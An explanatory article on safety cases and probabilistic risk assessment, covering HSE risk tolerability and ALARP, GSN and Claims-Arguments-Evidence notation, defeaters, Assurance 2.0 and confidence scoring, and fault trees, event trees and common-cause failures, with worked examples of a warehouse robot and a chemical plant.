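# Safety Cases and Quantitative Risk Assessment for Complex Automated Systems

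## What do safety cases and quantitative risk assessment try to show?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Quantitative risk assessment estimates numerically how likely accidents are and how severe they would be; engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight call it probabilistic risk assessment. Both methods are used in industries where accidents may be too rare or too severe to learn about by waiting for them to happen. Nuclear operators, chemical companies and aircraft makers have used them for decades. More recently, researchers and developers have tried to extend them to software that learns, driverless cars and general-purpose AI models.

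### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as death, injury or property damage. With a household gas boiler, for example, carbon monoxide building up in a bedroom is a hazard, and the death of someone asleep there is a harm. Severity is how bad the harm is, likelihood is how frequent or probable it is, and risk combines the two.

What counts as the hazard is partly a matter of convenience, since one could go further back and call the gas itself the hazard. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, discussed the same difficulty for flammable substances in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It chose to treat the storage of the substance as the hazard because that description leads to practical measures, such as storing less of it or switching to something safer.

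A risk analysis answers three questions, according to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answer takes the form of a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. For the boiler, with figures invented for illustration, the list might begin like this:

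| Scenario | Times per million boiler-years | Deaths | Times per million boiler-years with at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked flue; occupants fall ill and recover | 100 | 0 | 101.2 |
| Blocked flue; one sleeper dies | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Gas leak; explosion kills a family of five | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 |

The last column adds up the frequencies from the bottom. Plotting it against the number of deaths gives a risk curve. Kaplan and Garrick preferred this curve to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because multiplication can hide the difference between a single death and the death of a family. In the table, it gives the second and third lines the same value, one expected death per million boiler-years.

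A critic can always object that the list of accidents leaves out the one to worry about. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the analyst should add a category for all unlisted accidents and estimate its frequency from the fact that none has happened so far. If unlisted accidents had a true frequency φ, the chance of seeing none in T years of experience would be e^(−φT). Boilers have millions of boiler-years of experience, so a high φ is hard to believe. For a new kind of machine, T is small, so the absence of unlisted accidents rules out very little. Kaplan and Garrick also pointed out that the alternatives to any technology have unlisted accidents too, though an older technology may have fewer because it has had more time to fail in different ways.

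### Broken parts, wrong designs and missing knowledge

A boiler's gas valve may stick because a spring has worn out. This is a random hardware failure. It affects one boiler at an unpredictable time, but engineers can estimate how often it will happen from the records of many similar valves. The usual defence is redundancy, meaning a second valve that closes if the first does not.

Now suppose the boiler's control program contains a mistake that keeps the valve open whenever two sensors give a certain pair of readings. Every boiler of that model has this fault, even when no part has worn out, and a second identical controller would fail at the same moment. HSE drew this distinction between wear and design faults for reactors in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). One remedy is design diversity, in which separate teams design the main part and its backup.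 HSE judged this very effective for simple devices but expected only a modest gain for complex software, since experiments had found that programmers who tackle the same problem independently sometimes make similar errors.

Uncertainty also comes in two kinds. The first is chance variation. An engineer who knew the exact failure rate of a valve still could not say whether the valve in a particular house will stick this winter, and studying more valves would not change that. The second is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the failure rate, which more data can reduce. Kaplan and Garrick separated the two by using "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a person's state of knowledge. A full answer then gives a probability about a frequency, such as 90 per cent confidence that fatal flue blockages happen no more than three times per million boiler-years, because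 a single figure would not show how much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge.

In complex automated systems, less of the risk comes from worn parts and more comes from design errors and gaps in knowledge. Many functions interact, so parts that each work as intended can still be dangerous in combination. Software carries out most of those functions, and HSE warned that as a program becomes more complex, fundamental design faults become more likely and harder to find. Many such systems also work in an open environment, such as a street, where the designer cannot list in advance everything the system will encounter.

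Some automated systems learn their behaviour from data. A boiler controller might learn when a household is at home and heat the rooms accordingly, following a rule that no engineer wrote. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case. The developers of the most advanced AI models fit billions or trillions of internal values to data, and so have no complete blueprint of the system's logic. Observing such a model in the laboratory gives limited assurance about how it will behave elsewhere. A new AI model largely lacks both the kind of design that explains a valve's behaviour and the records that would give its failure rate.

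### Rules that prescribe and rules that set goals

Regulators can control hazards with prescriptive rules that specify what to build, such as the width of a flue and its distance from a window. These rules are easy to check, but whoever writes them must have foreseen the design. Goal-setting rules instead specify the result, and the operator must work out how to achieve it and argue that the system is safe. The operator sets out this argument in a document called a safety case.

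Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The Nuclear Installations Act of that year is still the basis for licensing nuclear sites, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires licensees to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

Safety cases spread to offshore oil after fire and explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Until then, inspectors had enforced rigid regulations that applied equally to all installations, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990 and made 106 recommendations (Barrell, 1992). Operators would now have to identify the hazards on each platform, show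 how they controlled them, and get the authorities' approval for the resulting safety case. The regulations requiring this took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE.

Large-scale risk estimates originated separately in the United States. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated how likely reactor accidents were and how many people they would kill. In 1981 Kaplan and Garrick wrote that its risk curves were probably the best known.

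Goal-setting suits new technology because no one has to rewrite the law for each invention. HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that HSE took this approach in January 2026, treating AI as covered by existing law. The drawbacks are that the operator who writes the argument wants it to succeed, and that the regulator needs enough expertise to find its flaws. British law still sets prescriptive requirements for some higher-risk work, and HSE expects recognised good practice as a minimum, whatever a risk estimate shows.

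### How safe is safe enough

An operator who must argue that a system is acceptably safe needs to know what counts as acceptable. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so in 1988 and distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. Tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible, whereas accepting it means taking it pretty well as it is.

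HSE extended the scheme beyond nuclear power in 2001. It has three bands, set by an individual's chance of dying from the activity in a year:

| Band | Annual risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers; above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | The activity stops or changes, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator must reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
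| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually ask for more, though cheap improvements remain a duty |

These figures are guidelines, and HSE warns against using them as rigid benchmarks. They are still in use. HSE says that the framework and its principles have not changed and that it still relies on them.

HSE based the limits largely on risks people already tolerated, not on a theory of justice. One in 1,000 was roughly the risk run by the most exposed groups in industries such as mining, and one in a million is close to the risk from electricity. HSE also concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, well within the tolerable band, so most of the practical pressure comes from the duty to reduce risk further.

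The boiler example also shows that the average risk can be low even when some people face a much higher one. In the late 1990s the public's annual risk of death from gas, averaged over the whole population, was 1 in 1,510,000, which is below the broadly acceptable threshold. HSE still kept up its enforcement because some landlords skipped simple safety checks and their tenants ran a much higher risk than the average.

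Kaplan and Garrick would have questioned the bands. They argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that a sensible person compares the options and picks the best mix of cost, benefit and risk. HSE argues, however, that a pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no upper limit on what one person may have to bear for the good of others. Its framework therefore takes costs into account in the middle band but does not let them justify a risk in the top band.

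The weighing follows the principle known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable": an operator must go on reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. As HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, the test goes back to a court case of 1949, Edwards v National Coal Board. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example with money values from 2003. A chemical plant has 25 years left to run, and its owner estimates the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year. The explosion would kill 20 people, injure 40 permanently and 100 seriously, and leave 200 with slight injuries. At £1,336,800 per death, the deaths contribute

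20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,684.

Adding the injuries brings the total benefit of removing the risk entirely to £9,283. To favour safety, HSE multiplies this by a disproportion factor, which might be as high as 10 for such a serious accident, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, now values a death at £2,264,000, which would raise the figure for the deaths alone to £11,320.

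The sum is small, and it depends on the estimated frequency of 1 in 100,000. If the true frequency were ten times higher, the spending limit would be too. HSE therefore asks operators to test how much the result depends on such inputs. It also does not accept a cost calculation as a justification for an intolerable risk or plainly poor engineering.

The same arithmetic can justify a measure against a very small risk. In the hypothetical boiler table, one sleeper dies per million boiler-years. A carbon monoxide alarm that prevented all such deaths for ten years would be worth £22.64 at today's value, before any disproportion factor, so a landlord could hardly argue that a £20 alarm is an unreasonable expense.

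Limits on individual risk do not account for how many people a single accident kills, so regulators also draw a curve of the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people, much like the last column of the boiler table, and set a limit on it. HSE fixed one point on this limit. For a single major industrial site, it considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Extending the limit to other death tolls requires choosing a slope. If F × N stays constant, the limit for accidents that kill 500 or more people is ten times lower, at 1 in 50,000 a year. A steeper line would express a stronger aversion to large disasters. HSE took its point from the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable around the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. It cautioned that the point might not hold for a burst dam or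 a crush in a stadium, so a limit of this kind needs a new justification for each new type of accident.

### Risk numbers as evidence in a safety case

A risk estimate can support a safety case but cannot replace it. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its boiler is acceptably safe in a ventilated house with yearly servicing. It might support this claim partly with an estimate that each occupant's risk of death is below 1 in a million a year. That estimate assumes that installers fit the flue correctly, the servicing takes place and the control program closes the valve when it should. Each assumption needs its own evidence, such as inspection records or a review of the program's design.

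Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, hold that a safety case has to rest on risk management. Without it, the case risks becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what its authors had already decided. Touzet and colleagues, who approach the question from risk modelling, reach a similar view. Because a safety case is built to support a claim and not to trace every path from hazard to harm, they want risk models to inform safety cases, not be replaced by them.

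When engineers put the chance of a serious reactor failure at 1 in a million a year, HSE wrote, it would be wrong to take the figure literally. It means that the chance is about a hundred times lower than risks people can judge from experience, such as that of dying in a motor accident, provided that the plant is well built, well maintained and properly run. The calculation assumes those conditions, so the rest of the safety case has to show that they hold.

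## How is a safety case built?

Engineers usually build a safety case from the top down. They start with the claim that the system is acceptably safe and split it into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test report or an analysis, can support each one directly. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body, sets out this work in six steps that Tim Kelly developed at the University of York. This section uses an invented warehouse robot as an example.

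### From the system description to the evidence

Building a safety case starts with defining the system and where it will operate. Suppose a driverless cart carries goods along warehouse aisles that it shares with people on foot. It weighs up to 500 kg and travels at up to 1.5 metres per second. When a laser scanner on the front detects something within 2 metres, a controller applies an emergency brake. The safety case covers only adult staff on the warehouse's concrete floor, so a company that wants to use the cart in the car park needs a new argument.

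Next, the engineers list the hazards in a log and keep it up to date. The robot's log has four:

1. The robot drives towards a person it has not detected.
2. The scanner detects a person but the brake does not engage.
3. The brake engages but the robot needs more than 2 metres to stop.
4. The robot stops so sharply that its load falls on someone.

The fourth hazard comes from the safety device itself, which is easy to overlook if the team thinks of the brake only as protection.

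The team then states the top claim, that the robot is acceptably safe for people on foot in this warehouse, and chooses a strategy for splitting it into sub-claims. Here the team writes one sub-claim for each hazard. Another strategy is to claim compliance with each safety standard that applies, and the worked example in the SCSC standard, a factory press, uses both. Each sub-claim has to be a statement that could be true or false. The team keeps splitting claims until evidence can settle each one, and it records any assumptions it makes along the way.

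Sometimes the evidence doesn't support the whole claim. For example, braking tests that used only half loads support a claim only about half loads. SCSC advises the author to weaken the lowest claim to fit the evidence and then work back up, checking every claim that depended on it. The company must then run more tests or limit the robot to half loads.

The team also has to keep the case current until the robot is retired. Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case starts with development and ends with decommissioning. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests before release are only one part of the argument. A software update, a new floor or a near miss would each be a reason to reopen the robot's safety case.

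### Two notations with a common root

Safety arguments draw heavily on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided an argument into six parts in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). For example, the claim might be that a robot will stop within 2 metres, and the data might be the results of 50 braking tests. The warrant is the rule that links the data to the claim, in this case that a robot that stops within 2 metres on a test track will also do so in an aisle. The backing is the reason to trust that rule, such as knowledge of how brakes and tyres behave. A qualifier, such as "almost certainly", gives the strength of the claim, and a rebuttal gives an exception, such as a wet floor.

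Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at York in the early 1990s, turns such an argument into a diagram. It has six main elements:

| Element | Shape | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How a goal follows from the goals below it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that defines a term or limits the claim |
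| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a goal or strategy |

An arrow with a solid head means "supported by", and one with a hollow head means "in the context of". No goal may support itself, even indirectly. A hollow diamond under a goal marks an argument that the author has not yet developed.

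Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has only three elements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. An argument is the rule that connects the claim to its support, and evidence is an artefact that establishes facts people can trust. A CAE claim corresponds to a GSN goal, and CAE evidence to a GSN solution. The notations differ mainly in how they treat the reasoning. A GSN author may leave out the strategy where the step seems obvious, whereas CAE puts an argument between a claim and its support.

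### The warehouse robot's case

In GSN, the robot's safety case looks like this, with indentation in place of arrows:

- Top goal: The robot is acceptably safe for people on foot in the warehouse.
  - Context: Robot specification (500 kg, 1.5 m/s, software version 1.2).
  - Context: Warehouse plan (adult staff, concrete floor).
  - Strategy: Argue over each hazard in the log.
    - Context: Hazard log, hazards 1 to 4.
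    - Assumption: The log contains every credible hazard to people on foot.
    - Goal 1: The scanner detects any person in the robot's path at 2 m or more.
      - Solution: 600 trials with people walking and standing in the path; the scanner missed none.
    - Goal 2: The brake engages within 0.3 s of a detection, and also if the scanner or the power fails.
      - Solution: Timing records, and tests in which engineers unplugged the scanner and cut the power.
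    - Goal 3: The robot stops within 2 m of detecting a person, at top speed and with a full load.
      - Solution: 50 braking tests; the longest stop took 1.3 m.
    - Goal 4: Emergency braking does not dislodge the load.
      - Solution: 40 braking tests with the tallest permitted load; nothing fell.

A simple calculation backs up the tests for Goal 3. If the robot travels at speed *v*, the brake engages after a delay *t*, and the robot then slows at a constant rate *a*, the stopping distance is

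d = vt + v²/(2a).

With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² on dry concrete, the stopping distance is 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.20 metres, which leaves a margin of 0.8 metres.

### Two defeaters and the repairs

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. An undercutting defeater weakens the grounds for believing the claim but leaves open whether it is true.

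Suppose forklifts bring rain and oil in through the loading door. A technician tests the robot there and measures a deceleration of only 0.6 m/s². The stopping distance becomes 0.45 + 1.875 = 2.33 metres, so Goal 3 is false near the door. The measurement is a rebutting defeater. In GSN, the reviewer draws a dashed arrow from the new evidence to Goal 3 and puts a cross over the goal.

To repair the case, the engineers have to change the robot. They cap its speed at 1.2 m/s, which cuts the stopping distance on the wet floor to 0.36 + 1.20 = 1.56 metres. They then repeat the braking tests on wet concrete, correct the speed in the specification and reword Goal 3 to cover wet floors.

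The second defeater arises when a reviewer notices that all 600 detection trials used software version 1.1, while the robot runs version 1.2, in which programmers changed the filter that ignores dust. Nobody has shown that the new version misses people, but the old trials are now much weaker evidence that it detects them. This defeater undercuts Goal 1. It should target the link between the trials and the goal, because the trials remain a valid record of version 1.1. SCSC warns that reviewers can easily attack sound evidence by mistake when the fault is in how the author used it.

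This time the robot can stay as it is. The engineers repeat the trials with version 1.2 and add a sub-claim that the tested and installed software are the same. They support this sub-claim by comparing the two sets of files. They also add a rule that any software change reopens Goal 1.

Reviewers have little to guide their search for such problems. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts real examples into seven categories to make the search more systematic. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a standard form for recording each defeater, with fields for the claim it affects, the event that triggers it, the response and any remaining risk. On the card for the wet floor, the trigger would be rain and the response would be the lower speed limit.

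### Risk and confidence

Goals 1 to 4 belong to the argument about risk, because they are reasons why the robot is unlikely to hurt anyone. A separate argument about confidence gives reasons to believe the evidence. Someone may have set up the speed sensor wrongly, for instance, or the engineers who designed the brake may also have judged the tests. The sensor's calibration certificate and proof of the testers' independence would help address these doubts.

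If an author mixes the safety argument with the confidence argument, details such as calibration certificates soon obscure the hazards. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) therefore lets the author put a small black square on a link or an item of evidence to refer the reader to a separate confidence argument. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) adds a third argument, the conformance argument, to show that the system meets the required standards.

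### Assurance 2.0

In most safety cases, some steps are inductive: the sub-claims strongly support the claim above them but do not guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue in *Assurance 2.0* that each step should be "as deductive as possible", so that the claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. Where this is not possible, they say the safety case's author must acknowledge the gap and give it special attention. They also recommend building the argument from five standard kinds of step: splitting a claim, replacing it with an equivalent one, making it more precise, calculating a value, and bringing in evidence.

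The robot's case fails this test. Goals 1 to 4 could all hold while the robot reverses over someone's foot, because the hazard log does not mention reversing. GSN allows the author to assume, without support, that the log is complete. Assurance 2.0 makes this assumption a side claim, which is a condition for the step to be valid and needs its own evidence, such as the records of a hazard workshop and near-miss reports from similar robots.

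The step needs a second side claim, that the remaining risk is tolerable and the company has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable. Without it, the four statements about detection and braking do not establish that the system is "acceptably safe". No workshop can prove that a hazard list is complete, so the deductive form does not remove that doubt, but it does put the doubt into a single statement that a reviewer can challenge.

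Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether a piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they discuss, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true with its probability if *c* is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

The 600 trials used the old software, so a perfect score was likely whether or not the new version works. The probability might be 0.95 if it works and 0.90 if it does not. The measure is then 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03, so the trials provide almost no evidence about version 1.2. If the engineers repeat them with version 1.2, the probability of a perfect score might still be 0.95 if the scanner works but only 0.10 if it is faulty, which raises the measure to 0.85/1.05, or 0.81. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgements such as "low"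 and "high", but even a rough judgement would have exposed the problem with the old trials.

Under Assurance 2.0, a safety case is acceptable only when its authors have dealt with every doubt they have identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This does not require certainty. For example, a robot's scanner might miss someone lying flat on the floor, below its beam. The team can change the robot, or examine the danger and openly accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to a case about cyberattacks, notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to decide how much confidence is enough.

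### Putting a number on confidence

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in the top claim. Many use Bayesian networks, in which an analyst links uncertain statements with arrows, enters a probability for each starting point and specifies how the other statements depend on them. Software then calculates the remaining probabilities. Others use Dempster-Shafer belief functions, which can represent ignorance. An analyst might assign 0.7 to a claim being true and 0.1 to it being false, and leave 0.2 uncommitted.

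In a 2016 study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related method, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, they reproduced the worked example published with each technique, then changed the inputs to see whether the answer still made sense. They found counterexamples to nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for this test.

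In one counterexample, Graydon and Holloway applied a Dempster-Shafer method to an argument covering 21 hazards. With good evidence for every hazard, the top claim scored 0.801 for sufficiency. They then replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that was 0.9 insufficient, and the score fell only to 0.765. The good evidence about the other 20 hazards masked a problem that any safety engineer ought to investigate. Next they merged nineteen of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what was known about it, and the score fell to 0.079. The score therefore depended on how the analyst happened to divide up the hazards.

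A method based on Bayesian networks had the opposite fault and barely reacted to an important input. When confidence that the hazard list was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent. Another method rated a hazard log partly by whether a different person had checked it and whether there was information about the staff's competence. A log written by one engineer and checked by another could score highly even if both were known to be incompetent, because a record of their incompetence counted as information about competence.

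Only two of the twelve proposals included any empirical assessment, one an experiment with 31 master's students and the other a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was no plausible justification for relying on any of these techniques when deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that most of these failures come from relying on one calculation for too much. In their method, reviewers calculate confidence only after looking for defeaters and checking that the argument is sound. Reviewers would therefore have rejected the argument with one very weak hazard claim before calculating a score. The method also multiplies confidence in the sub-claims by confidence in the side claim. In the hazard-list example, 90 per cent confidence in the sub-claims and 85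 per cent in the list give 76.5 per cent overall, and near-zero confidence in the list gives a result near zero.

The formula for combining sub-claims depends on how they relate. Suppose testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the program text gives 90 per cent. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5 per cent. But if reviewers are only 90 per cent sure of that independence, confidence is 89.5 per cent, lower than for testing alone. Where sub-claims cover separate hazards, the formula is an average of their confidence levels, weighted by each hazard's share of the concern.

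Using the wrong formula to combine confidence in separate claims can make a safety case look stronger than it is. The robot has to detect a person, engage the brake and stop in time, and a failure at any stage can cause an injury. If confidence in these three claims is 95, 95 and 50 per cent, multiplying them gives 45 per cent, while a simple average gives 80 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby's reply is convincing on masked evidence, provided that reviewers do catch the weak claim, but less convincing on the division of hazards. They call that example contrived, because a good argument divides naturally and the confidence in each part would change with the division. Sensible weights would help. If a group of hazards carries half the total weight, splitting it into ten parts that share that half leaves the average unchanged. But someone has to choose the weights, and Graydon and Holloway found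 no trustworthy source for such figures. They also asked for evidence that different analysts reach similar results and that high scores go with fewer accidents, which worked examples cannot supply. Practitioners seem unpersuaded so far. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves report that few participants in interviews and surveys showed much enthusiasm for quantitative methods. They recommend their own figures as a supplement, for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is worth gathering.

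### Language models as authors and critics

A full safety case can run to several hundred pages, so researchers have tried using large language models to help draft and review them. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Odu and colleagues, which found model-written cases "relatively good" but not good enough to certify a critical system without human intervention. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested four models as reviewers of cases written in GSN. The models found some faults but sometimes reported others that did not exist, and many of their comments were too generic to help an author.

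Rohlinger and colleagues studied 171 defeaters that a language model generated for two real safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One useful defeater was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single system to detect dangerous beam losses. A vaguer one was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the car's machine-learning system, with no indication of which claim this affected.

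Two human reviewers scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Their agreement was poor, ranging from 0.442 down to −0.024 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring, and it averaged 0.84 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. But they trained it on defeaters that the two reviewers had scored alike, so that average measures how well the program imitates those reviewers, not whether it can recognise a real danger. Newer models may well write better defeaters, but people would still have to agree on what makes a defeater good.

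*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), a set of NASA slides, asks whether searching for defeaters adds to ordinary safety analysis or replaces it, and at what cost. The question matters in the robot example, where a good hazard analysis should have found the wet-floor problem before anyone wrote the argument. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, raises a different concern by distinguishing cases that are good because their authors struggled from cases that are good despite the struggle. If engineers come to understand a system by working out its safety argument, a model that writes the argument for them may leave them knowing less about the hazards.

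## How are failure rates combined into an accident probability?

A serious accident in a well-protected system usually needs several failures at once, and most such combinations have never happened. Analysts therefore estimate how often each part fails, work out which combinations would cause an accident, and calculate how likely those combinations are.

A hypothetical chemical plant has a tank that overheats if its main cooling pump stops. Two backup pumps must then run for ten hours while staff make the contents safe. If the backup cooling fails, a relief valve should open before the tank bursts.

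### Where failure rates come from

A failure rate, written λ, is the number of failures per hour of operation. If engineers record five failures in 50,000 hours of running one type of pump, they estimate λ at 1 in 10,000 per hour. Provided that the rate stays constant, the chance that a pump fails within *t* hours is

P = 1 − e^(−λt).

Over ten hours, λt is 0.001 and the probability of failure, P, is 0.0009995, so analysts use λt as an approximation of P when it is this small. The approximation is inaccurate over long periods, such as 10,000 hours, when λt is 1 but P is 0.63.

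If the failure rate is constant, a pump that has run for a year is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. Real parts often have higher failure rates when they are new and when they wear out. Physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger accident, reports about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running the Space Shuttle's main engines. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and three in the second, so the average rate would be too low for the first half and too high for the second.

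Backup equipment can also fail unnoticed while it stands idle. If technicians test it every *T* hours, a failure lasts T/2 on average before they find it, and the chance that the equipment is already broken when needed is about λT/2. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, described such a calculation for the system that shuts a reactor down in an emergency. The record held one failure in 659 reactor-years, which a test in Germany had revealed. With monthly tests, the system would stay broken for about two weeks per failure, so the chance of failure on demand was

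(1/659) × (2/52) ≈ 0.00006.

This was four to five times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had asked the Lewis panel to review.

A plant's own records are the most relevant source of failure rates but often contain too few failures. Handbooks pool records from many sites, which provides more data but mixes different conditions of use. Manufacturers also test parts, sometimes under extra stress to make them fail sooner. Estimates can differ widely between sources. Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, report that Japanese data give lower failure rates than American data for several kinds of pump and for emergency diesel generators, in some cases by a factor of about ten.

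When records and tests are lacking, analysts ask experts for estimates. Lewis and colleagues defended this practice by pointing to horse races, where the final odds match the results very closely over time. They worried more about events that no expert had experienced, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree works down from an unwanted event to the failures that would cause it. An OR gate means that any one of the inputs is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. For the tank's backup cooling, the tree looks like this:

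- Top event: the backup cooling fails (OR)
  - V: a technician has left the outlet valve closed
  - Both pumps stop within the ten hours (AND)
    - Pump A stops (OR)
      - A: pump A breaks down
      - E: the pumps' shared electricity supply fails
    - Pump B stops (OR)
      - B: pump B breaks down
      - E: the pumps' shared electricity supply fails

With a plus sign for OR and multiplication for AND, the tree becomes

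V + (A + E)(B + E) = V + AB + AE + EB + EE = V + E + AB.

The terms AE and EB drop out because E alone already stops both pumps. The remaining terms are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event: {V}, {E} and {A, B}. Suppose the closed valve has a probability of 0.0001, the electricity failure 0.00001, and each pump breakdown 0.001. If these events are independent, then

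P ≈ 0.0001 + 0.00001 + (0.001 × 0.001) = 0.000111.

The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases in which two cut sets occur together, but the excess is negligible here. Skipping the algebra would cause a larger error. An analyst who multiplied the probabilities of the two pump branches, 0.00101 each, would estimate the probability of losing both pumps at about 1 in a million, when the true figure is 11 in a million.

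Lewis and colleagues write that real systems can have billions of paths through the logic. So analysts find the cut sets with software such as SAPHIRE, which Idaho National Laboratory documents.

### From an initiating event to the outcomes

An event tree works forward. It starts with an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether that safeguard works. Suppose the main pump stops once in ten years and the relief valve sticks once in 100 demands:

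| Backup cooling | Relief valve | Outcome | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | The tank stays cool | 0.09999 |
| Fails | Opens | The tank vents and the plant loses the batch | 0.000011 |
| Fails | Sticks | The tank bursts | 0.00000011 |

The last line is 0.1 × 0.000111 × 0.01, or about one burst every nine million years. The two diagrams join at the first branch, where the fault tree supplies the 0.000111. A second fault tree could supply the figure for the relief valve.

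Multiplying the probabilities along a branch is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier events in that branch. Suppose that one in 20 stoppages of the main pump is caused by a failure of the electricity supply it shares with the backup pumps. The backup cooling is then certain to fail too, so these stoppages alone cause the tank to burst 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005 times a year, or once in 20,000 years. This is about 450 times the rate implied by the table.

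### Failures with a common cause

A shared electricity supply is easy to draw in a fault tree, but redundant parts have many other possible causes of failure in common. The same technician may service both pumps with the same wrong oil, or a fire may reach both. Analysts often account for such causes with a beta factor, the fraction of one part's failures that also disable the other.

Take two channels that each fail at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour. If they are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

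0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

or 1 in 100 million. If 5 per cent of failures are shared, the shared part alone is

0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005,

or 5 in a million, which is 500 times larger. A third identical channel would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too. Cutting the beta factor to 1 per cent, for example by buying the second channel from another maker, would reduce the risk about fivefold.

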